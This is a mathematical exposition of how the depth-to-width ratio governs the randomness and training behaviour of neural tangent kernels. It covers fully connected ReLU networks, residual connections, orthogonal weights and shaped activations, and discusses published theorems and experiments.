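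$$\Theta(x,x) = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\big\|\delta^{(\ell)}\big\|^2\,\big(2M_{\ell-1} + 1\big) \;+\; M_L + 1 .$$

Each $M_{\ell-1}$ comes from the forward pass and each $\delta^{(\ell)}$ from the backward pass. The 1 in each bracket comes from the biases, which start at zero but are still trained. The last two terms belong to the output layer, whose weights have variance $1/n$ because no ReLU follows that layer.

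### The kernel at infinite width

If depth stays fixed while the width $n$ goes to infinity, every $M_\ell$ and every $\|\delta^{(\ell)}\|^2$ converges to a fixed value by the law of large numbers, so the kernel is the same in every random draw. Jacot and colleagues proved in 2018 that it also stays constant during training. The derivative of the output with respect to one hidden weight is of order $1/n$, so a step that changes the output by a fixed amount moves each weight by about $1/n$. Together, the $n$ weights into a neuron shift its pre-activation by about $1/\sqrt n$. This shift goes to zero as $n$ grows, so the activations and the kernel built from them stay fixed. Training is then a linear problem with a known solution, but the hidden layers learn nothing about the data.

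For two different inputs of equal length, this fixed kernel $\Theta(x,x')$ tends to a quarter of $\Theta(x,x)$ as the network gets deeper, however similar the inputs are. Each term of the kernel contains the product $\delta^{(\ell)}\cdot\delta'^{(\ell)}$, to which a neuron contributes only if it is on for both inputs. A neuron that is on for one input is on for the other with probability $1-\theta_k/\pi$, which is about $1-3/k$ in layer $k$ because the angle $\theta_k$ falls as $3\pi/k$. Multiplying these probabilities from layer $\ell$ to layer $L$ gives about $(\ell/L)^3$, which averages $\tfrac14$ over all layers. A gradient step on one image therefore changes the output for every other image by about the same amount.

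Seleznova and Kutyniok (2022), in *Neural Tangent Kernel Beyond the Infinite-Width Limit*, proved that a quarter is also a lower limit for the ratio of the averages when depth and width grow together.

### The average kernel does not depend on the width

By the coin-flip argument for the on/off patterns, $\|\delta^{(\ell)}\|^2$ is independent of $M_{\ell-1}$. Under He initialisation their means are $\tfrac12$ and $M_0$. Adding up the layers gives

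$$\mathbb{E}[\Theta(x,x)] = (L+1)\,M_0 + \frac L2 + 1, \qquad M_0 = \frac{\|x\|^2}{n_0}.$$

This is exact at any width. For 10 hidden layers and an input with $M_0 = 1$, the mean is 17 whether the layers have 20 neurons or 20,000. *Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel* (Hanin and Nica, 2019) gives the result as $(L+1)(M_0 + \tfrac12)$, which counts the output bias as $\tfrac12$ instead of 1. The difference is negligible in a deep network.

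Guillen, Misof and Gerken (2026), in *Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams*, reach the same conclusion for every activation function with ReLU's scaling property. They use diagrams, a method borrowed from particle physics, to organise the corrections in powers of $1/n$. Their theorem concerns only the mean of $\Theta(x,x)$, so "the absence of finite-width corrections" on the diagonal, as the abstract puts it, is compatible with a kernel that varies strongly between draws. They describe the variance with other terms of order $1/n$. The squared-length ratio $X$ also has no finite-width corrections to its mean, although its variance depends on the width.

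The theorem was tested on five million randomly sampled four-layer ReLU networks at each of several widths. The average diagonal entry of the tangent kernel matched its infinite-width value at every width. The average entry for two different inputs approached its infinite-width value only as the width grew. For GeLU, a smooth relative of ReLU without the scaling property, the diagonal entries also needed a finite-width correction.

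Guillen and colleagues also prove that under balanced initialisation no term of the $1/n$ expansion grows exponentially with depth. The full sum can still grow exponentially in $L/n$, because terms like $(5L/n)^k/k!$ are each only a power of $L$ but add up to an exponential.

### How much the kernel varies between draws

The natural measure of the variation is the second moment divided by the squared mean. It equals 1 if every draw has the same kernel and 2 if the standard deviation is as large as the mean. Hanin and Nica show that for equal widths

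$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[\Theta(x,x)^2]}{\mathbb{E}[\Theta(x,x)]^2} \asymp e^{5L/n}.$$

The symbol $\asymp$ means that the left side lies between $c\,e^{5L/n}$ and $C\,e^{5L/n}$ for two fixed positive numbers that the theorem does not give. The result therefore describes the growth at larger ratios but gives little information about small ones. At $L/n = 0.1$ the exponential is 1.65. If $c = \tfrac12$ and $C = 2$, the left side could be anywhere from 1 to 3.3, where 1 is its minimum and means that the kernel doesn't vary at all. Hanin and Nica conclude that the standard deviation is at least as large as the mean whenever $L/n$ stays away from zero, but the theorem supports this only once $c\,e^{5L/n}$ exceeds 2.

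For the weights' part of the kernel, a short calculation supplies the missing constants. Its square is a sum over pairs of layers $\ell_1 \le \ell_2$. The layers before $\ell_1$ contribute their forward factor twice, and those after $\ell_2$ contribute their backward factor twice, which gives $1 + 5/n$ per layer. Each layer in between contributes one forward and one backward factor. In a wide network these are related only through the number of active neurons, which gives $1 + 1/n$. With $t = L/n$, summing over all pairs gives

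$$\frac{2}{t^2}\int_0^t (t-s)\,e^{5t-4s}\,ds = \frac{e^{5t}}{2t}\left(1 - \frac{1-e^{-4t}}{4t}\right).$$

Seleznova and Kutyniok derived this formula as the joint limit for networks whose input dimension $n_0$ is much smaller than the width. They train the weights directly, without the factor $\sqrt{2/n}$, so the weights' part outgrows the biases' part when the hidden layers are much wider than the input. They also give a longer formula for inputs whose dimension is comparable to the width. The table evaluates both, the second for an input of length 1 with $n_0 = n$:

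| $L/n$ | $e^{5L/n}$ | $n_0$ much smaller than $n$ | $n_0 = n$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.65 | 1.45 | 1.26 |
| 0.5 | 12.2 | 6.9 | 3.9 |
| 1 | 148 | 56 | 23 |
| 2 | 22,000 | 4,800 | 1,600 |

In the middle column, the standard deviation equals the mean at $L/n \approx 0.19$. For small $L/n$, the relative variance is about $\tfrac{11}{3}L/n$, less than the $5L/n$ of the squared-length ratio, because the kernel averages over many layers.

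The exact values fall further below $e^{5L/n}$ as $L/n$ grows. At large ratios, the gap in the middle column is a factor of about $2L/n$, so no positive constant $c$ can work for all networks, although Hanin and Nica call their constants universal. Their theorem holds as long as $L/n$ stays within a fixed range.

Rare draws inflate the kernel's second moment, as they do for $X$. Much of the variation is in the kernel's overall scale, so setting the learning rate from each draw's actual kernel would remove that part.

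### Other weight variances

How much the kernel varies between draws depends strongly on the weight variance. Suppose the weights have $\kappa$ times the He variance and are trained directly. For $\kappa > 1$, where gradients explode, the formula in the middle column applies whatever the input dimension. For $\kappa < 1$, where gradients vanish, Seleznova and Kutyniok prove that the ratio of the kernel's second moment to its squared mean tends to 1 in the joint limit, so the kernel no longer varies between draws.

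When $\kappa < 1$, the kernel of a deep network is stable because it barely depends on the input. The weights' part of the kernel shrinks exponentially with depth, and the biases of the last few layers supply most of what remains. Their contributions add up to $1 + \kappa + \kappa^2 + \dots = 1/(1-\kappa)$, which is only 2 at $\kappa = \tfrac12$, so a network with hundreds of layers has the kernel of a shallow one. By the last layers, the two inputs of a pair switch on nearly the same neurons, so $\Theta(x,x')$ is close to $\Theta(x,x)$ for every pair. Seleznova and Kutyniok found in simulations that the ratio $\Theta(x,x')/\Theta(x,x)$ rises quickly with depth.

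### How much one step changes the kernel

Hanin and Nica also calculated how the kernel itself changes after one gradient step on a single input $x$ with squared loss. For equal widths and learning rate $\eta$, the size of the average change relative to the average kernel is

$$\frac{\big|\mathbb{E}[\Delta\Theta(x,x)]\big|}{\mathbb{E}[\Theta(x,x)]} \asymp \eta\,\frac{L^2}{n\,n_0}\,e^{5L/n},$$

again up to unknown constants. The proof counts sets of four paths through the network, as for the moments of the Jacobian. The factor $1/n$ appears because paths have to meet at a neuron for the step to alter the kernel. For a fixed depth the change therefore vanishes as the width grows, in line with the infinite-width theory.

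The input dimension $n_0$ appears in the formula only because the formula is for inputs of length about 1. If each input coordinate is of order 1, so that $\|x\|^2 \approx n_0$, the more general formula gives a relative change of $\eta\,(L^2/n)\,e^{5L/n}$. The mean kernel grows in proportion to $L$, so a sensible learning rate is of order $1/L$. The relative change is then about $(L/n)\,e^{5L/n}$, which depends only on the depth-to-width ratio.

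The next table gives the two expressions without their unknown constants, for inputs of 784 numbers (the size of an MNIST image):

| Network | $L/n$ | Input of length 1, $\eta = 1$ | Input numbers of order 1, $\eta = 1/L$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 layers of 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.00013 | 0.01 |
| 100 layers of 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| 100 layers of 100 | 1 | 19 | 150 |

The last row mainly shows that the calculation is no longer useful. The calculation assumes a small step, and that assumption fails when the kernel changes by many times its own size. The averages also come mostly from rare draws with very large gradients.

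For other weight variances, Seleznova and Kutyniok prove that with a constant learning rate the relative change goes to infinity for $\kappa > 1$ and to zero for $\kappa < 1$. The first result is partly due to the constant learning rate, which is unrealistic when gradients grow exponentially with depth.

### Measurements of the kernel

Seleznova and Kutyniok checked their formulas on ReLU networks of width 100, 200 and 500, with 500 random draws per configuration. The sampled second moments followed the theory closely in sufficiently deep and wide networks. They grew exponentially with $L/n$ at and above the He variance and stayed low at smaller variances. The values for pairs of different inputs varied only slightly more than the diagonal values.

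The limit theorem has a sharp boundary at $\kappa = 1$, but in finite networks the transition is gradual. Just below the He variance, the kernel's variation contains terms proportional to $1/(|1-\kappa|\,n)$. At width 200 and $\kappa = 0.95$, this factor is 0.1, which is not negligible. If the layers widen towards the output and $\kappa < 1$, the variation can peak at some depth and then fall, so beyond that depth a deeper network has a more predictable kernel.

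They also trained networks of 20 layers with 300 neurons each on MNIST, at 0.5, 1 and 1.1 times the He variance. At initialisation the kernel's values did not depend on whether two images showed the same digit. During training its values became larger for pairs showing the same digit than for other pairs, and changed fastest early on. The kernel changed noticeably even at half the He variance. The theorem predicts no change there in the limit, but it covers only a single step on one image, and training for many steps on many images can evidently still change the kernel.

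Matveev, Esser and colleagues (2026) made a more systematic comparison in *Deviations from the NTK Regime in CNNs under Joint Depth-Width Scaling*. They used fully connected and convolutional tanh networks with 2 to 32 layers, and the fully connected networks had depth-to-width ratios up to about 0.2. They set the weight variance below, at or above its balanced value and estimated the kernel's variation from 1,000 random draws per image. At and above the balanced variance, the variation in fully connected networks depended on depth and width only through their ratio. Below it, the variation was small and hardly depended on the ratio.

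They then trained each network to tell airplanes from frogs in small images, using a learning rate set from that draw's kernel. They computed the kernel's matrix of values on 256 images before and after training, and measured the change as one minus the cosine of the angle between the two matrices. This quantity, which they call rotation, ignores changes in overall scale. Rotation generally increased with the depth-to-width ratio at every weight variance, including the low one, where the initial kernel barely varied between draws. The kernel can therefore change during training even when it is predictable at initialisation.

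More rotation did not lead to better learning. At the balanced variance, the test accuracy of the fully connected networks fell as the depth-to-width ratio rose, even though all of them reached the same training error. Above the balanced variance, test accuracy dropped to chance. These results come from one two-class task with three training runs per configuration. The learning rate was matched to each draw to remove variation in scale, so the experiment shows only the effects of the ratio that remain after this correction.

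### The argument for a best ratio

Together, the theorems suggest that the ratio $L/n$ should be small but not zero. When it is zero, the kernel is fixed and the hidden layers learn nothing. When it is large, the kernel is so random that training becomes unstable. Hanin and Nica conjecture an intermediate regime of "weak feature learning", where depth and width are both large and $L/n$ is well below 1. In this regime, the network would train stably and still adapt its kernel to the data.

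Roberts and Yaida turn this idea into a formula. They start from the mutual information between two groups of neurons in the output layer, which measures how much the values of one group reveal about those of the other and is zero at infinite width. For groups of $m_1$ and $m_2$ neurons and a single input, they find

$$I = \frac{m_1m_2}{8}\Big(\frac{\nu L}{n}\Big)^2 - \frac{m_1m_2\,(20+3m_1+3m_2)}{48}\Big(\frac{\nu L}{n}\Big)^3 + \dots,$$

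where $\nu$ is 5 for ReLU and $\tfrac23$ for tanh. The first term rises with the ratio and the second falls, so the two together have a maximum. Splitting an output layer of $n_{\text{out}}$ neurons into equal halves puts it at

$$\Big(\frac Ln\Big)^{\!*} = \frac{4}{(20 + 3\,n_{\text{out}})\,\nu}.$$

For ReLU and ten outputs, the optimal ratio of depth to width is 0.016, or 16 layers at a width of 1,000. For tanh it is 0.12. Roberts and Yaida interpret the optimum as the boundary between networks that benefit from depth and networks too deep to train.

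The formula assumes an untrained network with balanced initialisation and a single input, and it keeps only two terms of an expansion in $L/n$. It also assumes that more mutual information is better, by analogy with methods that maximise a similar quantity to learn from unlabelled data. None of these assumptions involves the task or the training.

For ReLU, the maximum appears only because the series is cut off. Given the last hidden layer, the outputs are independent Gaussians with a common scale, $\sqrt{M_L}$, so one group of outputs carries information about the other only through this scale. As $L/n$ grows, the scale varies more from draw to draw, and by the log-normal law the mutual information grows without limit. With ten outputs and $L/n = 0.1$, the two-term formula gives about −2.5, although mutual information can never be negative. The true value is about 0.15, some twenty times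 the formula's maximum of 0.007. The formula counts variation between draws as a benefit, even though this variation makes deep, narrow networks hard to train.

The qualitative argument holds without the formula, but it doesn't single out a ratio. At small ratios, the relative change in the kernel is of order $L/n$, while its relative standard deviation across random initialisations is of order $\sqrt{L/n}$. The noise is therefore larger than the adaptation at every small ratio, and there is no threshold where it overtakes it. Whether a given amount of either helps or hurts depends on the data and on how well the learning rate compensates.

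### Learning features at infinite width

The lower half of the argument, that some depth relative to width is needed for the kernel to adapt, depends on how the weights and the learning rate scale with width. Hanin and Nica themselves mention the possibility that the usual scaling hides important parts of training. A network with one hidden layer is enough to see why. Compare

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum_{i=1}^n v_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i\cdot x) \qquad\text{and}\qquad f(x) = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n v_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i\cdot x),$$

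with all $v_i$ and $w_i$ of order 1 at the start. In the first network, a step that changes the output by a fixed amount moves each $w_i$ by about $1/\sqrt n$, so the neurons stop changing as the width grows. In the second, the gradient for each $w_i$ is of order $1/n$. If the learning rate is multiplied by $n$, each $w_i$ moves by an amount of order 1, and the output still changes by a fixed amount. The neurons then adapt to the data at any width, even though $L/n$ goes to zero.

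*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists both the "lazy" and "rich" limits among the main tools of a theory of deep learning. A version of the rich limit for deeper networks, called µP, lets practitioners carry over settings such as the learning rate from a small model to a large one. Some residual networks learn features even as width and depth go to infinity together.

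Multiplying the output by a large constant and reducing the learning rate to match makes a network "lazy", so that its kernel hardly changes during training even when $L/n$ is not small. Seleznova and Kutyniok note that this constant has to grow exponentially with depth when the weight variance is above the He value. How much the kernel changes therefore depends on the output scale as well as on $L/n$, and a designer can choose the two separately.

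The argument for a maximum ratio is much less sensitive to these choices. Multiplying the output by a constant multiplies every kernel by the square of that constant, so the ratio of the second moment to the squared mean doesn't change. µP keeps the variance of the hidden weights proportional to $1/n$, so the hidden activations vary between draws exactly as before. Rescaling removes the need for a minimum ratio, but it doesn't make deep, narrow networks any less random.

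## How architecture changes the dependence

The formulas so far describe plain fully connected networks, in which the signal passes through every weight matrix in turn. Other designs change the constant in front of $L/n$, and residual connections with small enough branches remove the dependence on the ratio.

### Residual connections

A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output. Hanin and Rolnick study networks of the form

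$$z^{(\ell)} = z^{(\ell-1)} + r_\ell\,N_\ell\big(z^{(\ell-1)}\big), \qquad \ell = 1, \dots, L,$$

where each $N_\ell$ is a small ReLU network, the residual branch, and $r_\ell$ is its scale, a number between 0 and 1. They prove that every moment of the final squared length is $\exp\big(O(\sum_\ell r_\ell)\big)$. The constant inside the $O$ depends on the moment but not on the number of branches. The mean stays bounded as the network gets deeper if and only if the sum of the scales converges.

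So the scales that keep the mean bounded also keep the variance bounded. For example, scales of $0.9^\ell$ add up to at most 9, and scales of $1/L$ add up to 1 at any depth. A fully connected network also needs extra width to keep the variance bounded, whereas residual branches can stay narrow. The theorem gives only an upper bound on the variance, not its actual size.

The condition on the plain sum depends on how the branch ends. *Commutative Width and Depth Scaling in Deep Neural Networks* (Hayou, 2023) requires only that the sum of the *squared* scales stay bounded, which allows $r_\ell = 1/\sqrt L$. In its networks, each branch ends with a weight matrix, so the branch output is as likely to be positive as negative. When the sum of skip and branch is squared, the cross term therefore averages to zero, and the branch contributes only through $r_\ell^2$.

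Hanin and Rolnick's branches end with a ReLU, so their outputs are never negative and add up from layer to layer. Yao, Wu and Gao (2025) prove in *Feature Learning Dynamics in Infinite-Depth Neural Networks* that networks with such branches can diverge with depth even when the branches are scaled by $1/\sqrt L$. With weights of variance $1/n$, a ReLU output averages about 0.4 times the root mean square of its inputs, which is at least 0.4 times their mean. The mean therefore grows by a factor of at least $1 + 0.4/\sqrt L$ per layer, or at least about 50 over a 100-layer network.

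### The log-normal law with skips

Li, Nica and Roy (2021), in *The Future is Log-Gaussian*, calculate the spread itself. Their network has a skip coefficient $s$ and a branch coefficient $r$, the same in every layer:

$$z^{(\ell)} = s\,z^{(\ell-1)} + r\,W^{(\ell)}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(z^{(\ell-1)}\big),$$

with Gaussian weights of the He variance $2/n$. The average squared length grows by about $s^2 + r^2$ per layer, so $s^2 + r^2 = 1$ keeps it steady. Relative to this growth, the final squared length is approximately log-normal, as in a fully connected network, and the main part of the variance of its logarithm is

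$$\beta = \frac2n + \frac Ln\cdot\frac{5r^4 + 4s^2r^2}{(s^2+r^2)^2}.$$

The $2/n$ comes from the random matrix that feeds the input into the first layer. The rest follows from one layer. Given $z^{(\ell-1)}$, the branch output is a Gaussian vector, and three things make the new squared length vary:

- The overlap between the branch output and the skip has variance $4s^2r^2/n$, relative to the old squared length.
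- The length of the Gaussian vector contributes $2r^4/n$.
- The share of the squared length that survives the ReLU varies with the direction of $z^{(\ell-1)}$ and contributes $3r^4/n$.

With $s = 0$ and $r = 1$, the fraction equals 5, as in the fully connected case. With $s = r = 1/\sqrt2$, it equals 2.25, which suggests that skip connections more than halve the variance.

This is misleading for an ordinary residual network, because $\beta$ is only part of the variance. The skip carries most of one layer's vector into the next, so when an unusually large share survives the ReLU in one layer, the same tends to happen in the next. Li and colleagues add a term for the covariance between layers. At $s = r = 1/\sqrt2$, their formula gives about $3.2\,L/n$ for this term, for a total of $5.4\,L/n$, slightly more than without skips.

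Small branches behave quite differently. With $s = 1$ and $r^2 = 1/L$, the depth cancels and the second term of $\beta$ is about $4/n$ at any depth. The covariance between layers adds less than $3/n$. The table gives the variance of the logarithm at width 100, without the fixed $2/n$:

| Network | 10 layers | 100 layers | 1,000 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No skips | 0.5 | 5 | 50 |
| $s^2 = r^2 = \tfrac12$, $\beta$ only | 0.23 | 2.3 | 23 |
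| $s^2 = r^2 = \tfrac12$, with covariance | 0.44 | 5.3 | 54 |
| $s = 1$, $r^2 = 1/L$, with covariance | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Skip connections reduce the network's dependence on $L/n$ only if the branches shrink as the depth grows. With a fixed branch coefficient, the network depends on $L/n$ as much as it would without them.

### Why fewer than half the neurons are active

In a fully connected network, each neuron is on with probability one half by symmetry. Skip connections break this symmetry. With them, the direction of $z^{(\ell)}$ performs a random walk on a sphere, and the size of each step is proportional to the length of $z^{(\ell)}$ after the ReLU. The steps are smaller in directions with less activity, so the walk spends more time there, and on average slightly fewer than half of the neurons are on. Li and colleagues call this hypoactivation.

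The deficit is of order $1/n$ per layer, but over $L$ layers it adds up to order $L/n$, the same order as the other terms. Because of it, the average squared length is also no longer exactly constant when $s^2 + r^2 = 1$. Hypoactivation lowers the average and the covariance between layers raises it. Together they multiply it by $e^{CL/n}$ for some constant $C$.

The law for ordinary residual networks depends on an unproved statement, Conjecture 5 of Li and colleagues. Under this conjecture, the direction of $z^{(\ell)}$ is close to uniform on the sphere, in the sense that the mean, variance and covariances of the share that survives the ReLU match the uniform case up to a relative error of order $1/n$, equally well in every layer. This is hard to prove because $n$ sets both the dimension of the sphere and the size of the steps. Simulations support the conjecture.

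A small change to the network removes the need for the conjecture. In a Balanced ResNet, each neuron in each layer uses either $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ or $\mathrm{ReLU}(-z)$, chosen by a fair coin flip at initialisation and fixed during training. For any vector $z$, the activations keep exactly half of the squared length on average, and the shares kept in different layers are uncorrelated because the coin flips are independent. Li and colleagues prove the log-normal law for this network with variance $\beta$ alone. At $L/n = 1$ and $s = r = 1/\sqrt2$, they put the resulting factor in the variance of the output at about 10, compared with about 250 for the ordinary network.

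### When the order of the limits stops mattering

In fully connected networks, the limit depends on whether width or depth goes to infinity first. *Width and Depth Limits Commute in Residual Networks* (Hayou and Yang, 2023) proves that the order makes no difference in residual networks whose branches are scaled by $1/\sqrt L$ and whose weights have variance $1/n$. As the width $n$ and depth $L$ go to infinity, at any relative rate, a pre-activation in layer $tL$ converges to a Gaussian with variance $e^{t/2}M_0$. The Wasserstein distance to this limit is at most a constant times $1/\sqrt n + 1/\sqrt L$.

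This follows from the formula for $\beta$. Weights of variance $1/n$ correspond to $r^2 = 1/(2L)$ in the notation above, so each layer adds a relative variance of about $2/(Ln)$ and $L$ layers add about $2/n$. This total doesn't depend on depth, so it vanishes as the width grows even if the depth grows too, unlike the $5L/n$ of a fully connected network.

Inputs also stay apart. For two inputs, Hayou and Yang's limiting equation reduces to

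$$\frac{d\rho}{dt} = \tfrac12\big(f(\rho) - \rho\big), \qquad 0 \le t \le 1,$$

where $f$ is the infinite-width correlation map of a fully connected layer. The entire residual network therefore moves the correlation about as far as half a fully connected layer would. A pair that starts at 0.3 ends at about 0.38 at any large depth, whereas 100 fully connected layers take it to 0.9965.

Hayou's 2023 paper extends the result to scales that differ from layer to layer. If every layer has scale $L^{-\gamma}$, the squares of the scales sum to $L^{1-2\gamma}$. As $L$ grows, this sum diverges for $\gamma < \tfrac12$ and the signal explodes. For $\gamma > \tfrac12$ the sum goes to zero, and the hidden layers leave the similarity between inputs unchanged in the limit. Among scales of this form, only $\gamma = \tfrac12$ gives a finite, non-trivial limit. Scales that don't depend on $L$ but decrease with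 the layer index $\ell$ can also work. One example is $1/\big(\sqrt\ell\,\log(\ell+1)\big)$, which works because its squares have a finite sum.

The newer proof improves the error in depth from $1/\sqrt L$ to $1/L$. Hayou and Yang let the depth go to infinity first, which leaves a random process, and approximating it in steps of $1/L$ gives an error of $1/\sqrt L$. Hayou lets the width go to infinity first, which removes all the randomness and leaves an ordinary differential equation, for which the error is $1/L$.

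A constant skip coefficient below 1 destroys the property. If each layer multiplies the skip by $s < 1$, each layer's contribution to the output decays exponentially with the number of layers after it, and the network again behaves like a long product of random matrices. Each layer then adds noise of order $1/n$, for a total of order $L/n$.

Hayou's formula for the mean squared pre-activation after $L$ layers, $M_0\prod_\ell(1 + r_\ell^2/2)$, is stated for every width but is exact only in the infinite-width limit. Its derivation relies on pre-activations being symmetric about zero, which with skip connections is true only in that limit. *On the infinite-depth limit of finite-width neural networks* (Hayou, 2022) solves the one-neuron case exactly. A neuron that starts negative never changes, and one that starts positive follows a geometric Brownian motion, so the mean square is $\tfrac12(1+e)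 \approx 1.86$ times $M_0$, whereas the formula gives $e^{1/2} \approx 1.65$ times $M_0$. The stability condition still holds, because ReLU never lengthens a vector and the mean square is therefore at most $e^{\sum r_\ell^2}M_0$.

#### Fixed width

The 2022 paper also describes what happens if the width stays fixed while the depth goes to infinity, again with scale $1/\sqrt L$. The pre-activations converge to a continuous random process,

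$$dX_t = \frac{1}{\sqrt n}\,\big\|\phi(X_t)\big\|\,dB_t, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1,$$

with $\phi$ the activation function and $B_t$ an $n$-dimensional Brownian motion. The distribution at $t = 1$ depends on $\phi$ and in general is not Gaussian. For one neuron with a linear activation it is log-normal.

If all $n$ neurons in a ReLU residual network became negative, every later branch would output zero and the vector would stop changing. Hayou proves that this has probability zero in the infinite-depth limit, unless the network starts with every neuron negative, as half of all one-neuron networks do. By contrast, a deep fully connected network of fixed width almost certainly has a layer in which every neuron outputs zero.

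The other is a change between widths 3 and 4, where the typical activation length goes from shrinking with depth to growing with it. This happens because the logarithm of the length drifts at a rate of $(K-2)/(2n)$ while $K$ neurons are positive, and $K$ averages about $n/2$. In fully connected networks, the typical length shrinks at every width.

### Residual networks during training

Results at initialisation do not automatically hold during training, because a gradient step on one layer depends on the weights of all the others. Zhang and Hayou (2026), in *Width and Depth Limits Commute During Training in Linear Residual Networks*, take the first step towards extending them to training, using residual networks with no activation function. They scale the branches by $1/\sqrt L$, use µP for the weights and learning rate, and train the residual weights by gradient descent on one example with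 target $y$.

After one step with learning rate $\eta$, the output converges in probability to $\eta\,y\,M_0\,e$, however width and depth grow. The factor $e$ arises because the mean square of the forward signal grows as $e^t$ through the network and that of the backward signal as $e^{1-t}$, so their product is $e$ in every layer.

Rare draws can still affect averages even when the output converges in probability. At any fixed width, the second moment of the output after one step goes to infinity with depth, because the size of the first update has no upper limit. Gradient clipping, which shrinks any update above a set size, prevents this, and the output then converges in mean square for any fixed number of steps, with an error of order $1/\sqrt n + 1/\sqrt L$.

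Yao and colleagues study networks with activation functions under the same branch scaling. They examine the correlation between the forward and backward signals, which arises because backpropagation uses the transposes of the forward pass's weight matrices. Many calculations ignore this correlation and give the backward pass an independent copy of the weights. At initialisation, the squared error from this simplification is of order $1/n$ at any depth.

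After one gradient step, part of the correlation remains even at infinite width. It contributes order $1/L^2$ per layer, compared with $1/L$ for the main effect of the update, so its total over the network is of order $1/L$ and vanishes as the depth $L$ grows. Yao and colleagues prove that training converges to a pair of coupled random processes, one running forward through the layers and one backward, in which the hidden features keep changing.

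The proof takes width to infinity before depth, covers a fixed number of single-example steps, and assumes that certain covariance matrices stay invertible. It also requires the activation function to have a smooth derivative, which excludes ReLU. Under these conditions, the features adapt to the data even though $L/n$ goes to zero.

### Orthogonal weights

Skip connections reduce each layer's effect, while orthogonal initialisation makes each layer less random. Multiplying a unit vector by a Gaussian weight matrix gives a vector with a random direction and, independently, a random length. A random orthogonal matrix randomises only the direction and preserves the length.

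The difference follows from the formula of Kogler and colleagues for leaky ReLU, in which $C_\alpha$ is $n$ times the variance of the layer factor. The random length accounts for 2 of this constant, so orthogonal weights leave

$$C_\alpha - 2 = 3\left(\frac{1-\alpha^2}{1+\alpha^2}\right)^2, \qquad \lambda \approx -\frac{3}{4n}\left(\frac{1-\alpha^2}{1+\alpha^2}\right)^2 .$$

Orthogonal weights eliminate the drift at $\alpha = 1$, where the network is linear, because a product of orthogonal matrices is orthogonal. For pure ReLU, they only reduce the constant from 5 to 3. The ReLU removes a share of the squared length that depends on the vector's direction, and no weight matrix that randomises the direction can prevent that.

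In a ReLU network whose layers all have width $n$ and whose weight matrices are each $\sqrt2$ times an orthogonal matrix, the second moment of $X$ is exactly $\big(1 + \tfrac{3}{n+2}\big)^L$. With 100 layers of 100 neurons, this is 18, compared with 132 for Gaussian weights, and the median of $X$ is about 0.22, compared with about 0.08. The ratio $L/n$ still determines the spread, but with a smaller constant.

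Orthogonal weights have a much larger effect on tanh networks than on ReLU networks. Day, Kahn and Roberts found that these weights keep the fluctuations of a tanh network from growing with depth, to leading order in $1/n$. Near zero, $\tanh z \approx z - z^3/3$, so a layer changes the squared length from $\sum_i z_i^2$ to about $\sum_i z_i^2 - \tfrac23\sum_i z_i^4$. Orthogonal weights preserve the first sum exactly, and all the randomness comes from the second.

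At the balanced weight variance the mean squared activation falls as $1/(2\ell)$, so the second sum becomes less important with depth. Layer $\ell$ adds variance of order $1/(\ell^2 n)$ relative to the signal, and the sum of these terms stays bounded however many layers there are. A ReLU layer behaves the same at every input scale, so the relative variance it adds does not shrink with depth.

### Shaped activations

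Shaping moves the activation function towards the identity as the network grows. In *The Neural Covariance SDE*, Li and colleagues give ReLU two slopes that depend on the width:

$$\phi(z) = \begin{cases}\big(1 + c_+/\sqrt n\big)\,z & z > 0,\\[2pt] \big(1 + c_-/\sqrt n\big)\,z & z \le 0,\end{cases}$$

where $c_+$ and $c_-$ are constants, and they adjust the weight variance to keep the mean length steady. In the joint limit, with $t = \ell/n$, the correlation between two inputs then converges to the solution of a stochastic differential equation:

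$$d\rho = \Big[\tfrac12(c_+ - c_-)^2\big(f(\rho)-\rho\big) - \tfrac12\rho(1-\rho^2)\Big]dt + (1-\rho^2)\,dB_t .$$

The first term is the pull of the activation function towards $\rho = 1$, with the same map $f$ as before. The other two come from finite width and would also appear in a network without activation functions. When $c_+ - c_- = 1$, the pull is the same as in a residual network with $1/\sqrt L$ branches, except that here $t$ runs to $L/n$ instead of 1.

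The exponent $\tfrac12$ on $n$ is the only one that gives a nontrivial limit. A kinked function is a linear function plus a multiple of $|z|$. The linear part does not change angles, and the average of its product with $|z|$ is zero by symmetry, so the pull on the correlation is proportional to the square of the difference in slopes. If that difference is of order $n^{-p}$, the total pull over $L$ layers is about $Ln^{-2p} = (L/n)\,n^{1-2p}$. As $n$ grows with $L/n$ fixed, the pull vanishes for $p > \tfrac12$ and the network behaves as if it were linear. For $p < \tfrac12$, which includes unshaped ReLU ($p = 0$), the pull grows without limit and every pair of inputs ends up fully aligned.

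Shaping prevents the collapse that depth alone causes, but some dependence on the ratio remains. The squared length of one input still follows a geometric Brownian motion, and its logarithm has variance $2L/n$, compared with $5L/n$ without shaping. Angles between similar inputs also shrink, because the noise in the equation is proportional to the angle. Even in the linear limit, a small angle typically falls as $e^{-L/(2n)}$. Narrow shaped networks are therefore still random and lose information with depth.

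Combining shaping with orthogonal weights would remove these effects too. With slopes of 1 and $1 - 1/\sqrt n$, the orthogonal formula gives a variance of about $3/n^2$ per layer, or $3L/n^2$ over $L$ layers, which goes to zero when depth and width grow in proportion.

For smooth activation functions, Li and colleagues use $a\sqrt n\,\phi\big(z/(a\sqrt n)\big)$, which stretches the function until the signal sees only the region around zero. Here the squared length can become infinite at a finite ratio $L/n$, with positive probability, if and only if

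$$\tfrac34\,\phi''(0)^2 + \phi'''(0) > 0,$$

for functions with $\phi(0) = 0$ and $\phi'(0) = 1$. Tanh is safe because its second derivative at zero is 0 and its third is −2. For softplus, $\ln(1+e^z)$, a smooth relative of ReLU, the answer depends on which point of the curve one moves to the origin. The paper gives the safe region as shifts of at least $\ln\tfrac54$, but its own derivatives lead to $\ln\tfrac74 \approx 0.56$. The shift of about 0.41 that earlier work had found by numerical search, which the paper describes as stable, then falls on the unstable side.

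### Using the same weights again

A recurrent network applies the same weight matrix at every step, so its depth is the number of steps. The layer factors are therefore not independent, and Li and colleagues point out that this breaks the argument for a stochastic differential equation.

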